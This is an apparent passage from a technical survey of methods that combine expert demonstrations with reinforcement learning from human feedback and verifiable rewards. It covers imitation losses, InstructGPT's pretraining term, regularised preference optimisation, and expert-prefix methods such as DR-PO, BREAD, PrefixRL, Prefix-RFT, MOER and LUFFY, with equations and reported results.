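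The supervised loss solves a problem that resembles reward over-optimisation. Human players try few of the possible actions, so the data don't determine the values of the rest. Ordinary Q-learning updates towards the highest estimated value in the next situation, which may belong to an action nobody tried, and any error in that estimate then spreads to earlier situations. The supervised loss keeps the estimated values of untried actions low.

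The system trained first on human play alone and then on a mixture of human play and its own. It kept the human examples permanently and applied the supervised loss only to them. Over the first million steps, it outscored the same kind of learner trained without demonstrations in 41 of 42 games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. It beat pure imitation in 39 games but surpassed the best human demonstration in only 14.

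Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, taught a simulated hand with 24 joints to open doors, use a hammer, and move and turn objects. They collected 25 demonstrations per task, cloned them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy* (2022) gives the gradient of their method:

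$$\sum_{(s,a)\sim \pi} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+\; \sum_{(s,a)\sim D} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,w(s,a)$$

The first sum is the ordinary policy gradient on the policy's own attempts. The second is the imitation gradient, with a weight $w$ that decays to zero during training. If $w$ were constant, this would be the gradient of the objective at the start of this section.

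Without demonstrations, the hand needed carefully designed rewards to learn the tasks, and it developed odd strategies that failed when conditions changed. With demonstrations, its movements looked natural and held up better to such changes. A follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), found that the trained policies outperformed the demonstrations while keeping their style. This is encouraging for language models, whose demonstrations may also contain qualities that the reward leaves out. However, the method also starts from a policy cloned from the demonstrations, so these results don't isolate the effect of the imitation loss. In *Dexterous Imitation Made Easy*, cloning followed by plain reinforcement learning also reached high success rates.

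The same term can hold a policy back. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) warns that an imitation loss prevents the policy from improving much beyond the demonstrator, because every update pulls it back. The remedy is a filter that drops the loss wherever the policy's action looks better than the expert's. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) uses a slightly more cautious version, which keeps the loss as long as

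$$Q(s,a_E) > Q(s,\pi(s)) - \epsilon\,|Q(s,\pi(s))|$$

If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the policy's action has an estimated value of 10, imitation continues until the expert's action has an estimated value of 9 or less.

Such a filter would be risky with a fixed reward model. A robot that overestimates an action can try it and see the result, which corrects the estimate. A fixed reward model that overrates apologetic summaries gets no such correction, so the filter would switch off imitation where the policy had started to exploit the error.

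### Pretraining text in InstructGPT

The best-known supervised term in RLHF is the one that Ouyang and colleagues added to protect InstructGPT's older skills, such as translation and reading comprehension. Their method, PPO-ptx, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty, and $z$ is a passage of the text used to pretrain GPT-3, the base model. For every response in online training, they used eight pretraining passages, and they multiplied the pretraining gradient by $\gamma = 27.8$. The extra passages doubled the training time.

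Here are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | After SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |

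The pretraining term recovered most or all of the performance PPO had lost on the first three tests. It had little effect on labellers' preferences between the models, although a higher $\gamma$ lowered the reward model's score.

A stronger KL penalty did not achieve the same result. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the penalty relative to GPT-3 itself. The regressions on SQuADv2 and DROP remained, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on responses to customers' prompts, few of which resemble these tests. The pretraining term acts directly on a much wider range of text.

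The pretraining term also could not replace the penalty. Even with the pretraining term, human ratings were poor at $\beta = 0$ and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. This fits the difference between the two divergences, because the pretraining term preserves what the model could already do, while the penalty discourages new kinds of response.

Pretraining text helps preserve a model's general ability to predict text but, unlike expert responses, contains no particular guidance on how to summarise the beach post well. It may also preserve faults. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the largest PPO-ptx model gave fewer truthful answers than the PPO model under all three prompt formats. In the worst case, the rate fell from 94.4% to 61.0%, towards GPT-3's 43.8%. PPO-ptx shows that a likelihood term can work alongside a learned reward in online training, but leaves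 open whether expert responses would prevent over-optimisation.

### How much old text the loss can protect

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, examined the same kind of forgetting in a 3-billion-parameter model. In each round of their main experiments, the model generated several responses per prompt, and they fine-tuned the model on the one that a learned reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension scores fell steadily, while common-sense scores rose and then fell.

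They tried mixing pretraining text into training, with up to four times as much old text as new. They compared this with averaging the weights of the models from before and after RLHF:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging gave a better balance between reward and older skills on two of the three groups of tests, even though it used no stored text. It also did better than KL penalties of several strengths in a comparison using PPO.

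Lin and colleagues suggest that the stored text was too small a sample. It contained about 400 million tokens, or 0.03% of the pretraining data, so some skills may hardly have appeared in it. An imitation loss has the same limitation, because it protects only the skills that the demonstrations cover. If the demonstrations are all summaries, they do little to protect the model's ability to translate.

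### Deriving an imitation loss from uncertainty about the reward

So far, the imitation loss has been a practical addition. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive one from the problem of over-optimisation itself. Many reward models can fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and they may disagree widely on responses that nobody compared. Liu and colleagues therefore look for a policy that does well even under an unfavourable choice of reward model:

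$$\max_\pi \min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L_D(r)\Big\}$$

The response $y$ comes from the policy and $y_0$ from a baseline, such as the preferred responses in the data. The baseline is necessary because comparisons provide information only about differences between scores. $L_D(r)$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on the stored comparisons, which is large when the reward model fits them badly.

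The inner minimisation selects a reward model that gives the policy a low score relative to the baseline. Lowering the score of a response that often won its comparisons increases $L_D$, but lowering the score of one that never appeared in them has no effect on $L_D$ unless the reward model's weights link it to others. The policy therefore gains little from high scores that the data do not support. This is a form of pessimism that doesn't require an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

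The next step is to exchange the maximum and the minimum. In general the order matters, because the second choice can depend on the first. The two orders give the same result if the objective is concave in the policy and behaves like a convex function of the reward model. It is concave in the policy because average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the negative KL is concave. The condition on the reward model holds if, for example, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but it is not guaranteed for a neural network of fixed size.

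After the exchange, the inner problem is to find the best policy for a given reward model. Its solution is the reweighted reference model from the discussion of the KL penalty, $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, which achieves a value of $\beta \log Z_r(x)$. The whole problem becomes

$$\min_r \Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0)\big] + L_D(r)\Big\}$$

Finally, write the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as DPO does: $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. The two $\log Z_r$ terms in the brackets cancel, leaving $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0 \mid x)$ and a constant. In $L_D$, only differences between scores matter, so $Z_r$ cancels there too and the DPO loss remains. The result is regularised preference optimisation (RPO):

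$$\min_\theta \Big\{-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\big] + L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)\Big\}$$

The first term is an imitation loss on the baseline responses, with weight $\eta\beta$.

Liu and colleagues illustrate its effect with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only comparison prefers A to B. The DPO loss is then

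$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Any policy with $\pi(B) = 0$ and $\pi(A) > 0$ minimises the DPO loss. DPO may therefore give half the probability to the worst response, because splitting the probability equally between that response and A gives the same loss as putting it all on A. An imitation loss on A removes the tie, because $-\log\pi(A)$ is smallest when A has all the probability. Changing $\beta$ would not help, since it affects only the size of DPO's gradient on each comparison, while the imitation loss also changes the gradient's direction.

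For $N$ comparisons, the theorem bounds how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of any other policy $\pi$:

$$\frac{\sqrt{6}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

Here $R$ is the range of the rewards, $C$ measures how well the comparisons cover $\pi$ and the baseline, and $\iota$ grows with the complexity of the class of reward models. Only the policy used for comparison needs coverage. However, the constants are so large that with $R = 4$ and $C = \iota = 1$, the bound falls below the full range of the rewards only after about 900,000 comparisons. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the form of the loss than for its benefit in a training run.

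### Testing the loss on stored comparisons

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred responses as the baseline. Both methods learned from stored comparisons, without a separate reward model or new responses:

| Test | First model, DPO | First model, RPO | Second model, DPO | Second model, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
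| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with the first model and 54% with the second. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so the standard error is about four percentage points and neither figure is clearly above 50%.

They also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO, and took this as a sign of less over-optimisation. This evidence is weak, because the imitation loss raises that probability directly, and because Rafailov and colleagues had found that quality can improve while it falls.

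Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) later reported a less favourable comparison in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Reddit summaries and used a gold reward model to label the comparisons and judge the results. With a weak KL coefficient of 0.01, DPO with an imitation loss still over-optimised. Its win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the training data, then fell as the KL continued to rise.

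On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, RPO's answers beat the dataset's preferred responses 66.5% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 71.1% for DPO. RPO also scored slightly lower on MT-Bench (5.29 against 5.39) and about the same on AlpacaEval 2.0. Nguyen and colleagues included RPO as a baseline for their own method, so it might have done better with a more carefully tuned weight on the imitation loss.

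The three-response example may explain why the loss is less effective on text. In that example, giving A all the probability leaves none for C. But a 40-token summary might have a probability of $10^{-12}$, and raising this a thousandfold still leaves almost all the probability for other responses. The imitation loss can therefore restrain the policy on text only if what the policy learns from one summary generalises to others.

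### What carries over to online training

In RPO, a single network is both the policy and the reward model, so making a preferred response more probable lowers the implied reward of other responses relative to it. In PPO or GRPO, the reward model is a separate network that has finished training. An imitation loss on the policy doesn't change the reward model's scores, so a response mistakenly scored 5 keeps that score. The objective at the start of this section therefore doesn't have RPO's guarantee, even though it contains the same supervised term.

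The derivation does suggest another way to use the stored responses online. Its third step gives a loss for a reward model, which combines the Bradley–Terry loss with

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y_0)\big]$$

This extra term raises the scores of the baseline responses and lowers high scores elsewhere. One could train a reward model with this loss and then run ordinary online training against it with a KL penalty. At its optimum, that training would produce the policy covered by the theorem. However, $Z_r$ is hard to estimate because it averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a response that scores one point above the rest counts about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as much as each of them, so an estimate from samples would miss the rare responses that contribute most to the average.

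The proof also assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from one distribution. If labellers judge the policy's responses as it learns, each batch of comparisons depends on the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues leave that case to future work.

None of these experiments added expert responses to online training against a learned reward model and measured the effect on over-optimisation. The game and robot experiments used expert demonstrations, but their rewards came from the game or simulator. InstructGPT and the models from Lin and colleagues were trained on newly sampled responses with learned rewards, but the stored text came from pretraining data. The RPO experiments used preferred responses but did not sample new responses during training.

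Gao and colleagues' gold and proxy reward models would allow a direct test of whether demonstrations supply information about quality that the proxy lacks. One group of policies would train against the proxy alone, and another against the proxy with an added imitation loss on demonstrations. If both groups had the same gold score at every KL, the imitation loss would only be slowing the policy's movement away from its starting point, as the KL penalty did in their experiment. If the second group had a higher gold score at the same KL, the demonstrations would have supplied the missing information.

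## Starting the model's attempts partway through an expert response

A demonstration can be a starting point for the policy's own attempts, as well as text to copy through an imitation loss. The training program gives the policy the opening of a stored expert response (an expert prefix), lets it write the rest, and assigns a reward to the finished text.

Researchers call this a reset because the learner begins in a chosen situation instead of at the start of the task. Resetting a robot can mean physically arranging its joints and the objects around it. A language model's situation is only the prompt and the text so far, so a program can recreate any situation exactly by feeding both to the model.

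### Dataset Reset Policy Optimization

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, brought resets into training with a learned reward model. Their method, DR-PO, begins like the standard pipeline, with a fine-tuned policy and a reward model fitted to human comparisons. It also needs a set of stored responses, which don't have to carry any labels. Each round of online training then has four steps:

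1. Pick a stored response at random and cut it at a random point.
2. Give the current policy the prompt and the text before the cut, and let it finish the response.
3. Score the result with the reward model, and record $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for each token the policy wrote.
4. When the batch is full, subtract the KL penalty from the rewards and update the policy with PPO.

Suppose the program cuts a 40-token summary of the beach post after 15 tokens, and the policy writes another 25. PPO changes the probabilities of those 25 tokens. The 15 human tokens are only context, and nothing in the objective raises their probability. The penalty also covers only the new tokens. If the policy has doubled the probability of each one, the log-ratio is 17.3, compared with 27.7 if it had written all 40 tokens.

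The theory assumes that the stored responses come from the fine-tuned model. With $K$ rounds, responses of $T$ tokens and a maximum reward of $R$, the trained policy's true reward falls below that of a chosen comparison policy by at most

$$\big(\sqrt{C_1}+\sqrt{C_2}\big)\,\varepsilon_r \;+\; 2T\sqrt{C_3}\,\varepsilon_Q \;+\; \frac{2T^{3/2}R\log C_3}{\sqrt{K}} \;+\; \beta T\log C_3$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and $\varepsilon_Q$ is the value model's error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts per round. $C_1$ measures how well the fine-tuned model covers the comparison policy over whole responses, and $C_3$ measures the same coverage over single steps. $C_2$ is the worst coverage of any policy that the KL penalty allows.

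Resets matter for the second term because starting attempts from stored text lets the value model learn about every situation the stored data cover, including those a good policy would visit. Without resets, it would learn only about situations the current policy reaches. The proof does not need pessimism, and the algorithm uses only ordinary maximum likelihood and regression.

The first term is much less reassuring. For 40-token responses, a maximum reward of 1, $\log C_3 = 1$ and a target gap of 0.1, the settings that Chang and colleagues prescribe allow a KL of up to 280 billion nats at every step, which is no restriction. The theorem is a good argument for resets as a way to learn values, but gives little reason to trust a fixed reward model on unfamiliar text.

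### Summaries and conversations

For the Reddit experiments, the program cut summaries that people had written. The policy and the reward model each had 2.8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared 600 of each policy's summaries with the human ones, and the results are averages over three training runs:

| Method | Win rate | Reward model's score | KL from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% | −0.51 | – |
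| DPO | 52.6% | – | 37.3 |
| PPO | 62.3% | 1.17 | 16.3 |
| DR-PO | 70.2% | 1.52 | 16.8 |

DR-PO's win rate was about eight points higher than PPO's at almost the same KL. This is what we would expect if the demonstrations supplied information about quality that the reward model lacked. But DR-PO also scored higher on the reward model, so it may simply have optimised that score better. The table compares finished policies, so it cannot show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

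DR-PO and PPO both scored 33.7 on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, so DR-PO's summaries were no closer to the human ones in wording. This is expected of a method that never trains on the human tokens.

Using resets for a larger share of the attempts generally raised the win rate. In single runs, it was 60.7% with no resets, 66.5% when half the attempts used them and 68.5% when all did. The exception was a dip to 64.3% at three quarters. The policies also summarised news articles without further training. DR-PO's summaries beat the reference in 12.0% of comparisons, compared with 8.5% for PPO's and 10.5% for those of a model fine-tuned on news.

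Chang and colleagues trained models with 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on Anthropic's set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's answers to those from PPO and DPO, and DR-PO improved about as much as PPO did as the models got larger. These models are small by current standards, but the DR-PO experiments are still the main evidence on resets with a learned reward. The experiments on the later methods below all use verifiable rewards, mostly in mathematics.

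### Finding a useful starting point

Resets help with mathematics problems that the policy rarely solves from the start. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It then solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. Groups without a success give GRPO no training signal. If an expert supplies the first eight steps, the policy succeeds a quarter of the time, and 90% of groups contain a success.

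Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *BREAD*, search for how much of the expert's solution to give the policy. The policy first makes eight ordinary attempts. If any is correct, GRPO uses that group as usual. If all fail, the program divides the expert's solution into ten parts and adds the first half to the prompt. It lengthens this prefix if all eight new attempts fail and shortens it if all succeed, halving the search range each time. The search stops when some attempts succeed and others fail, and the program trains only on the text the policy wrote.

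BREAD beat GRPO alone in all four comparisons, but it clearly beat supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO only on the harder dataset, NuminaMath-CoT:

| Policy and test | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | BREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 59.0% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| 3B, MATH | 68.1% | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| 1.5B, NuminaMath-CoT | 34.7% | 24.2% | 36.1% |
| 3B, NuminaMath-CoT | 47.5% | 53.7% | 64.7% |

On NuminaMath-CoT, the 3-billion-parameter run used expert text for 36.7% of the problems. It reached the same final accuracy as supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, but used about a quarter of the computation. Supervised fine-tuning hurt the smaller model on this dataset. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to expert steps that are too large for the model to follow.

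A walk along a number line illustrates the idea. The expert jumps two or more places at a time, but the student can move only one, so it cannot copy the expert. A student that moves at random has at most a 1.3% chance of reaching a goal 100 places away within 1,000 steps. If it starts from an expert's stop two places short of the goal, it has at least a 64% chance of reaching the goal within 20 steps. It can learn the last stretch first, then the one before it, and finally join them into a complete route. A student that cannot finish even from a late stop gains nothing, and according to the paper, some small models may be in that position.

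### When no expert opening is available

When users ask a question, the model has to write the whole answer itself. *When All Rollouts Fail* (a 2026 paper on guided training) therefore objects that a policy may learn to continue an expert's partial response without learning to reach that point on its own. Such a policy could suffer from the compounding errors that Ross and colleagues analysed.

BREAD reduces the risk by using expert text only when ordinary attempts fail. DR-PO cuts the expert response at random points, so its policy still gets some practice at writing openings: in a 40-token summary, about one cut in ten falls within the first four tokens. The policy had also already learned to write openings during supervised fine-tuning.

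Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, tested transfer more directly with a method called PrefixRL. They started with 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. They kept sampling from the base model until it produced one correct solution per problem, then cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. They trained on the resulting 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals, with no gradient on the prefix tokens. Because the "expert" was the model itself on a rare success, the prefixes were very off-policy, meaning that the policy would almost never write them on a given attempt.

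On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy without a prefix rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. PrefixRL used half as much computation as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to reach the same training reward, even counting the computation used to find the solutions. Prefixes from a different model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, worked about as well for Llama.

To isolate the transfer, Setlur and colleagues also trained only on prefixed problems. Accuracy improved first at prefix lengths near those used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually with no prefix. The transfer took longer when training used only very long prefixes, but there was still a measurable gain after 800 updates.

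The policy never practised the early stretches of a solution, so joining up stretches, as in the number-line example, cannot fully explain this. Changes in its weights must have altered how it began solutions. In one problem, more than half the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem and, influenced by these, the policy initially used it in nearly 90% of its continuations. Training on the reward made that approach less common and favoured another that had appeared in under 2% of them. The same shift appeared when the policy solved the problem from the beginning.

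How closely the prefix relates to the training problem seems to matter. In one experiment, the prefix was a different problem with its solution, and the model trained on a second problem. When the same strategy solved both, this training raised success within four attempts to 63% on the second problem and 60% on the one in the prefix. Ordinary training on the second problem alone reached 18%. When the problems were unrelated, the prefix brought no such benefit.

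Starting attempts from fixed text need not reduce exploration. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning drove the policy's entropy as low as 0.01, while PrefixRL preserved most of the entropy. In tasks that combine reasoning with software tools, *E3-TIR* (2026) also found that attempts branching from expert prefixes had higher entropy and more varied rewards than attempts branching from the model's own text.

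There is also a theoretical reason why adding prefixed problems need not change the goal. If one policy can reproduce all the correct solutions, it gets the maximum reward with and without prefixes. Any policy that maximises the combined reward must therefore also maximise the reward on the original problems. This argument works for an answer checker, which gives every correct solution the top score. It would not apply directly to human summaries under a learned reward, because they seldom get the top score.

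### Training on the opening as well

In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) separate methods with an explicit imitation loss from those that use demonstrations only to anchor exploration. The distinction matters because a policy trained only on its continuation of the expert's prefix can drift from the expert's way of writing as long as it earns the reward. Training on the prefix too reintroduces imitation, because it raises the probability of the expert's tokens.

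In *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train on both the expert prefix and the model's continuation. Their method, Prefix-RFT, starts seven of eight attempts from the prompt and one from an expert prefix. It gives every trained token in the prefixed attempt, including the expert's, the advantage computed for the whole attempt. Imitation is therefore strongest on problems the policy can't yet solve. If the prefixed attempt succeeds and the other seven fail, its score is 1 and the group mean is 0.125, so its advantage is 0.875 (the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation). If all eight succeed, the advantage is zero and there is no imitation.

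The advantage can also be negative. If four ordinary attempts succeed and the prefixed one fails, the advantage is −0.5, and the update makes the expert's tokens less probable because the policy finished the solution badly.

Two further rules limit the expert's influence. First, only the 20% of prefix tokens where the policy has the highest entropy contribute to the update. This avoids large corrections where the policy is confident but disagrees with the expert. Second, the prefix gets shorter on average during training. The program picks a random prefix length between a lower limit and 95% of the demonstration, and gradually reduces the lower limit from 95% to 5%.

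With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, Prefix-RFT averaged 51.8% on six mathematics tests. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reached 48.2%, and LUFFY, which adds whole expert responses to the scored group, reached 50.1%. Variants of the method show how much depends on the treatment of the prefix:

| Starting point | Prefix tokens trained | Average accuracy |
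|---|---|---|
| Prompt only (ordinary reinforcement learning) | – | 45.5% |
| Prefix for one attempt in eight | None | 45.4% |
| Prefix for one attempt in eight | All | 45.7% |
| Prefix for one attempt in eight | Highest-entropy 20% | 51.8% |
| Same prefix for all eight attempts | None | 33.8% |

The second row suggests that showing the policy an expert prefix is useless unless the policy is also trained on that prefix, which conflicts with the results for BREAD and PrefixRL. One possible reason is that the methods compare attempts differently. BREAD compares several continuations of the same prefix, so the advantage reflects which continuation was better. Prefix-RFT compares a single prefixed attempt with seven ordinary ones, so the prefixed attempt's advantage partly reflects the help the prefix gave.

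The last row imitates DR-PO, and Huang and colleagues attribute its poor result to the policy being guided during training but not during use. DR-PO's own policy did best when every attempt started from human text, but it had already had supervised fine-tuning on such text and only had to write short summaries. PrefixRL's policies could also already write long chains of reasoning. Continuation-only training may therefore transfer best when the policy can already write openings of roughly the right kind.

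In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average loss on demonstrated tokens from 0.67 to 0.81, so the typical probability of such a token (the geometric mean) fell from 51% to 44%. Prefix-RFT ended with a loss of 0.45 (a probability of 64%), and supervised fine-tuning with 0.35 (70%). Training on a fifth of the prefix tokens thus reversed the drift away from the demonstrations and produced most of the increase in probability that supervised fine-tuning did. However, the experiments used an answer checker as the reward, and Huang and colleagues leave noisy rewards to future work.

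### How much of the response to give

A longer prefix makes success more likely but leaves less of the response for the policy to write. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, give this trade-off an exact form. Their method keeps a continuation if it is correct and otherwise uses the full expert response $y_E$. The KL from the resulting training text to the policy's own correct responses is

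$$\log\frac{p}{\pi(y_E \mid x)} - dS + (1-d)\log(1-d)$$

Here $p$ is the policy's chance of solving the problem alone, $d$ is its chance of finishing the prefix correctly in a new way, and $S$ is the negative log-probability of the rest of the expert's response. The first term is the distance if training always used the expert response. The last term is never below −0.37, so the best prefix is roughly the one with the largest $dS$.

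Suppose a short prefix leaves $S = 90$ nats with a 5% chance of success, a medium one leaves 50 with a 50% chance, and a long one leaves 10 with a 90% chance. Multiplying $S$ by the chance of success gives 4.5, 25 and 9, so the medium prefix is best even though the long one succeeds more often.

Wang and colleagues learn how much of the expert response to start from by checking whether the model's continuations succeed. Given 12 attempts at each problem, their 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models solved 67.3% and 70.0% of the problems in five mathematics tests, more than with any other method they compared. Average accuracy per attempt was slightly below that of the strongest alternative. Their formula's target is text close to the policy's own, because such text is easier to learn from. Training the policy to keep an expert's style would need a different target.

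### Replacing failed continuations

*MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines a shrinking prefix with the same fallback, called selective rollback. The prefix is the expert's entire chain of reasoning for the first 50 updates, then shrinks gradually to 10% of it. If the policy's continuation leads to a wrong answer, the program replaces the whole attempt with the full expert response. The response that includes expert text is therefore always correct, so its advantage is never negative and a bad continuation can't make the expert's tokens less probable.

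MOER trains on both the prefix and the continuation, but with a gentler loss than it uses for ordinary attempts. For a token with probability $p$, it multiplies the usual imitation gradient by the advantage and by $p/\max(p, 0.1)$. The second factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.001, and 1 for any token with probability above 0.1. MOER uses this loss on the continuation too because the continuation follows text that the policy would rarely have written, and Zhong and colleagues found that its tokens had lower probabilities than those in ordinary attempts.

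MOER used the same 7-billion-parameter base model and training problems as Prefix-RFT, with an answer checker as the reward and no KL penalty. It averaged 49.1% on the six mathematics tests and 59.0% on three tests of general reasoning, compared with 45.5% and 57.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning scored 48.2% in mathematics but only 44.8% in general reasoning.

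Without rollback, training collapsed and the mathematics score was 46.2%. Always using the full expert response with the same losses gave 48.6%, so shrinking the prefix added only half a point. Treating the continuation as an ordinary attempt lowered the score by 0.2 points and made responses excessively long late in training.

The accuracy gap between attempts with and without a prefix closed during training, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that the policy had learned the expert's reasoning. But the prefix was also shrinking, so the gap would have narrowed even if the policy had learned none of it. The scores on tests without prefixes are better evidence of transfer.

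Their rerun of Prefix-RFT scored 44.3%, while Huang and colleagues had reported 51.8%. They attribute its weakness to failed continuations, which rollback would have replaced. Still, the 7.5-point difference between the two runs is 15 times MOER's half-point lead over its closest competitor, so implementation details could easily change the ranking of these methods.

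## Scoring expert responses alongside the model's own

GRPO can also include a whole demonstration in the group of responses it compares. The demonstration receives a reward, and its advantage is computed along with those of the policy's own responses. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, the best-known method of this kind, and tested it only with verifiable rewards.

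### One expert response in a group of eight

For each mathematics problem, the policy writes seven solutions and LUFFY adds one written in advance by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Yan and colleagues discarded R1's incorrect solutions, so the expert response always scores 1. Like Prefix-RFT, LUFFY subtracts the group mean from each score without dividing by the standard deviation.

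Here are the resulting advantages as the policy improves:

| Correct solutions among the policy's seven | Expert response | Each correct solution | Each wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | – | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the first row, where ordinary GRPO would learn nothing, LUFFY learns almost entirely by imitation. In the third row, the expert response provides only a seventh of the positive signal, and the policy's own correct solutions provide the rest. As in Prefix-RFT, imitation therefore contributes less on problems the policy can solve. In LUFFY, however, the expert response can never have a negative advantage, because it is always correct.

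### Weighting the expert's tokens

GRPO multiplies each token's advantage by the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the policy that wrote it. A different model wrote the expert response, so the expert's part of the objective becomes

$$\sum_{t} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_E(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\,A_E$$

where $\pi_E$ is the model that wrote the response and $A_E$ is the response's advantage. This is importance weighting again. If R1 gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the policy gives it 0.02, the ratio is 0.025, because the policy would seldom have produced that token itself.

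Yan and colleagues prove that training with such ratios converges, in the sense that the gradient becomes small at some point during training. The proof assumes that the ratios stay between two fixed limits, and the bound gets worse as the limits move apart. The proof doesn't show that the resulting policy is good.

In practice, $\pi_E$ is set to 1 for every token. This avoids rerunning R1 to recover its probabilities, and avoids the mismatch between R1's tokenizer and the policy's. Any stored set of solutions can therefore be used, even when the author's probabilities can't be computed, as with solutions written by a person.

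With $\pi_E = 1$, the ratio is the policy's probability for the token, $p$. The update therefore raises the sum of the expert tokens' probabilities, whereas supervised fine-tuning raises the sum of their logarithms. The gradient with respect to a token's logit is $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$, so it is close to zero when the policy gives the token a very low probability.

As a result, training quickly reinforced expert tokens to which the policy already assigned high probability and ignored low-probability ones, which may contain the reasoning steps the policy had yet to learn. The policy's entropy collapsed much faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, and its early lead in accuracy disappeared.

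Yan and colleagues' remedy, policy shaping, replaces the ratio $p$ with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p + 0.1}$$

The gradient then gains an extra weight, $f'(p) = 0.1/(p+0.1)^2$. Here are the effects on three tokens, for an advantage of 1:

| Token's probability | Push in supervised fine-tuning | Push without shaping | Shaping weight | Push with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 8.26 | 0.082 |
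| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.28 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.009 |

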